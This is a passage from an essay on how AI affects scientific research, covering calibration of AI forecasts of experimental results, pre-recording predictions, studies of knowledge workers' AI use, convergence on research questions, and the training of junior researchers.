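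Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because the best model predicted only about 1.2 units of improvement when the actual improvement was 2. But any forecaster with incomplete information should show this pattern. A forecaster with no information should predict the average change every time, and would then underestimate every large improvement. A laboratory instead needs to know how much improvement to expect when the AI predicts a given amount. The published figures imply that each extra unit of improvement predicted by Opus 5.5 corresponded to about 0.8 units of actual improvement. Its predictions were therefore slightly too extreme, and a laboratory should reduce them by about a fifth.

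### Recording a prediction before the result

Researchers rarely find out how good their own predictions are. *Predicting experimental results*, a study in which 314 academics forecast the outcome of a large experiment, points out that people don't usually record such forecasts. As a result, researchers may rely on the wrong experts or ignore useful ones.

A written forecast is a more reliable record of a researcher's confidence than memory. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best possible method for multiplying two large grids of numbers would need about 4 times as much work when the grids doubled in width. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the true figure is about 4.8. A colleague who had written down a 99% probability would have a Brier score of 0.98 on that question. Without a written number, the same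 person can remember having had doubts.

Aaronson states probabilities for one open question, whether P ≠ NP. This is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson lowered the probability from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted a related conjecture, then raised it to 96% after they proved another. Nobody can score these forecasts until someone settles the question.

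Researchers can adapt the forecast-first procedure to a study. Before collecting data or looking at the AI's prediction, each member of the team writes down the effect they expect, a range they are 80% confident will contain the result, and what they would conclude from a result outside that range.

Researchers can test their judgment about what a result means by writing down in advance what they would conclude from different results. A researcher who planned to abandon a theory if the effect was below 0.05, but still believes it after finding an effect of 0.02, should have to explain why.

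The Social Science Prediction Platform collects such predictions from volunteers. One research team quoted there found that a record of predictions helps when people respond to a disappointing result by saying they never expected the programme to work. Deciding which outcomes to predict also led to useful conversations with policymakers and sometimes to changes in the programme.

How a team asks for predictions matters little, apart from the range of any slider it uses. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, found that people gave higher forecasts when the slider had a wider range. A team can avoid this by having people type a number.

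A scientist may finish only a few studies a year, too few to reveal much about their skill at predicting results. To build a longer record, they could predict other laboratories' results and the outcomes of small experiments within a project. But keeping score won't necessarily make them better at it. In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 projects. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than others, but repeat forecasters in general were not. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and people who were more confident were less accurate. A laboratory choosing between experiments should therefore give more weight to members with good records than to those who sound confident.

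### What studies of knowledge workers measured

Direct evidence on researchers and office workers is weaker than the evidence from experiments with students and programmers. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues summarise, people who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. This might mean that trust makes people careless, or that people sensibly think less about tasks the AI does well.

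| Evidence | Design | What it measured | Unaided skill measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Survey of 319 workers about 936 uses of AI | Reported critical thinking | No |
| Hümmer and colleagues | Three surveys over six months, with 21 to 36 people in each and no comparison group | AI use, confidence and answers to four mathematics problems | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Three preregistered studies with 2,691 people | AI use, time and effort on short tasks | Only time and effort, with no test after long AI use |
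| Sen and Jakkaraju | Comparison of two ways of combining an expert with AI | Joint accuracy in predicting merger returns | No |

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university. By the third survey, 96% used AI every day, up from 52% in the first. On the hardest problem, 48% of people were right, but about 83% believed they were. Fewer thought they could prove their answer was correct. The researchers conclude that AI has made checking solutions, rather than finding them, the main difficulty.

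The data are too limited to support that conclusion. People rated their confidence only if they had used ChatGPT, so the gap may compare different groups. The reported accuracy on the first three problems (95%, 81% and 67%) fits a group of 21 people, while the 48% on the last fits a group of 23, so the apparent decline may combine different surveys. People would probably do worse on harder problems without AI too.

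*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to treat people's reports of their own AI use with caution. One group said they would use AI for 33% of a set of simple tasks, but a similar group given the choice used it for 47%. People expected AI to save 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8. In another study in the paper, people randomly assigned to use AI on two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it. This is good evidence that using AI encourages more use in the short term, but it doesn't establish that anyone lost skill.

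*When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) tests whether the expert or the machine should go first when predicting how share prices will react to merger announcements. In one version, an expert chose the variables and the machine then fitted a formula to them. In the other, the machine searched through many variables by itself. The expert-first version predicted better, because the machine's broad search found patterns in past deals that did not hold in later ones.

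This supports having people frame a problem before a machine searches for the answer, at least when they know the field well. But the two versions differed in how many variables they used as well as in who went first, so telling the machine to use fewer variables might have made them equally accurate. The test also measured only the accuracy of the combination, so it can't show whether going first preserves the expert's own judgment.

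### Whether researchers converge on the same questions

If thousands of researchers ask the same few AI models what to study, many of them may get the same answer. Suppose a hundred laboratories each test the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first. Each makes a reasonable choice, but together they learn little more than one laboratory would. If they each tested a different one of the model's top hundred ideas, they would be much more likely to find the best one. Switching to another company's model may not help much, since the models Spiro compared tended to make the same errors.

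AI forecasts could also have the opposite effect. Vivalt found that the AI's ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict. Researchers could use those ranges to pick the studies with the least certain outcomes. Vivalt suggests that researchers attempt more ambitious projects.

Bibliometric studies, which analyse large numbers of publications, can test whether scientists who use AI cover a narrower range of topics. Following the same scientists before and after they adopt AI, and comparing them with similar scientists who adopt it later, would be better than simply comparing users with non-users. The simple comparison would be misleading because AI may spread first in fields with plentiful data, where many people already work on similar questions. Even with the better method, a narrower range would not prove that individual scientists had become worse at choosing topics, because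 they might be responding sensibly to what journals and funders reward.

### The apprenticeship problem

Junior researchers have traditionally done routine work such as cleaning data, checking references and rerunning analyses, which teaches them what real data look like and how results go wrong. If an AI does this work faster, senior researchers have little reason to give it to junior ones. Senior researchers can still check the AI's work because they learned how on earlier projects, but junior researchers may never learn to.

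Individual laboratories may be slow to fix this problem even if they recognise it. A laboratory that has students do routine work by hand loses time immediately, while much of the benefit goes to whoever employs the students later.

The evidence that juniors need this work is indirect, because it comes from two studies that didn't follow junior researchers. In the programming trial, people who had an AI assistant fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors. People who rely on such help for several years might end up like the accountants who could no longer do their work when their software disappeared.

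One reply is that juniors could learn faster by judging many more results. A doctoral student who completes one experiment every two months sees 24 results in four years. If an AI completed one each working day, the student would see 24 in about five weeks. The student could also compare many good and bad analyses of the same data, which few people have had time to do.

Some evidence supports this reply. Professional Go players improved sharply once they could study games with superhuman programs. Margondai and colleagues also cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills instead of eroding them. But Go players still have to choose their own moves in professional games, and students with calculators still have to decide what to calculate, whereas an AI research assistant can make that decision as well as do the arithmetic.

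People can also see many results and learn little from them. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiment, people learned most when they answered first and then read a simple explanation. DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding about repeat forecasters also suggests that volume alone isn't enough for learning. A student who skims an AI's 24 experiments without predicting any of the results may learn less than one who struggles through two experiments.

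Suitable practice material already exists. Bansal and colleagues have released their machine-learning ideas with the measured outcomes. At five minutes per idea, a student could predict the outcomes of all 269 usable ideas in about 22 hours, and the scores would provide the human comparison that the study lacks. Economics students could decide which of the discrepancies flagged by Schwartz and colleagues' workflow matter, then read an experienced economist's verdict.

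A department could test the two views by randomly assigning half of its new doctoral students to reproduce a few published studies by hand. The others would spend the same number of hours judging dozens of studies that an AI had reproduced, committing to a verdict on each before seeing the answer. A year later, both groups would review new studies without AI, some containing planted errors. The test should include kinds of error that neither group met in training, because students who have judged dozens of studies might recognise familiar mistakes without being able to diagnose unfamiliar ones.
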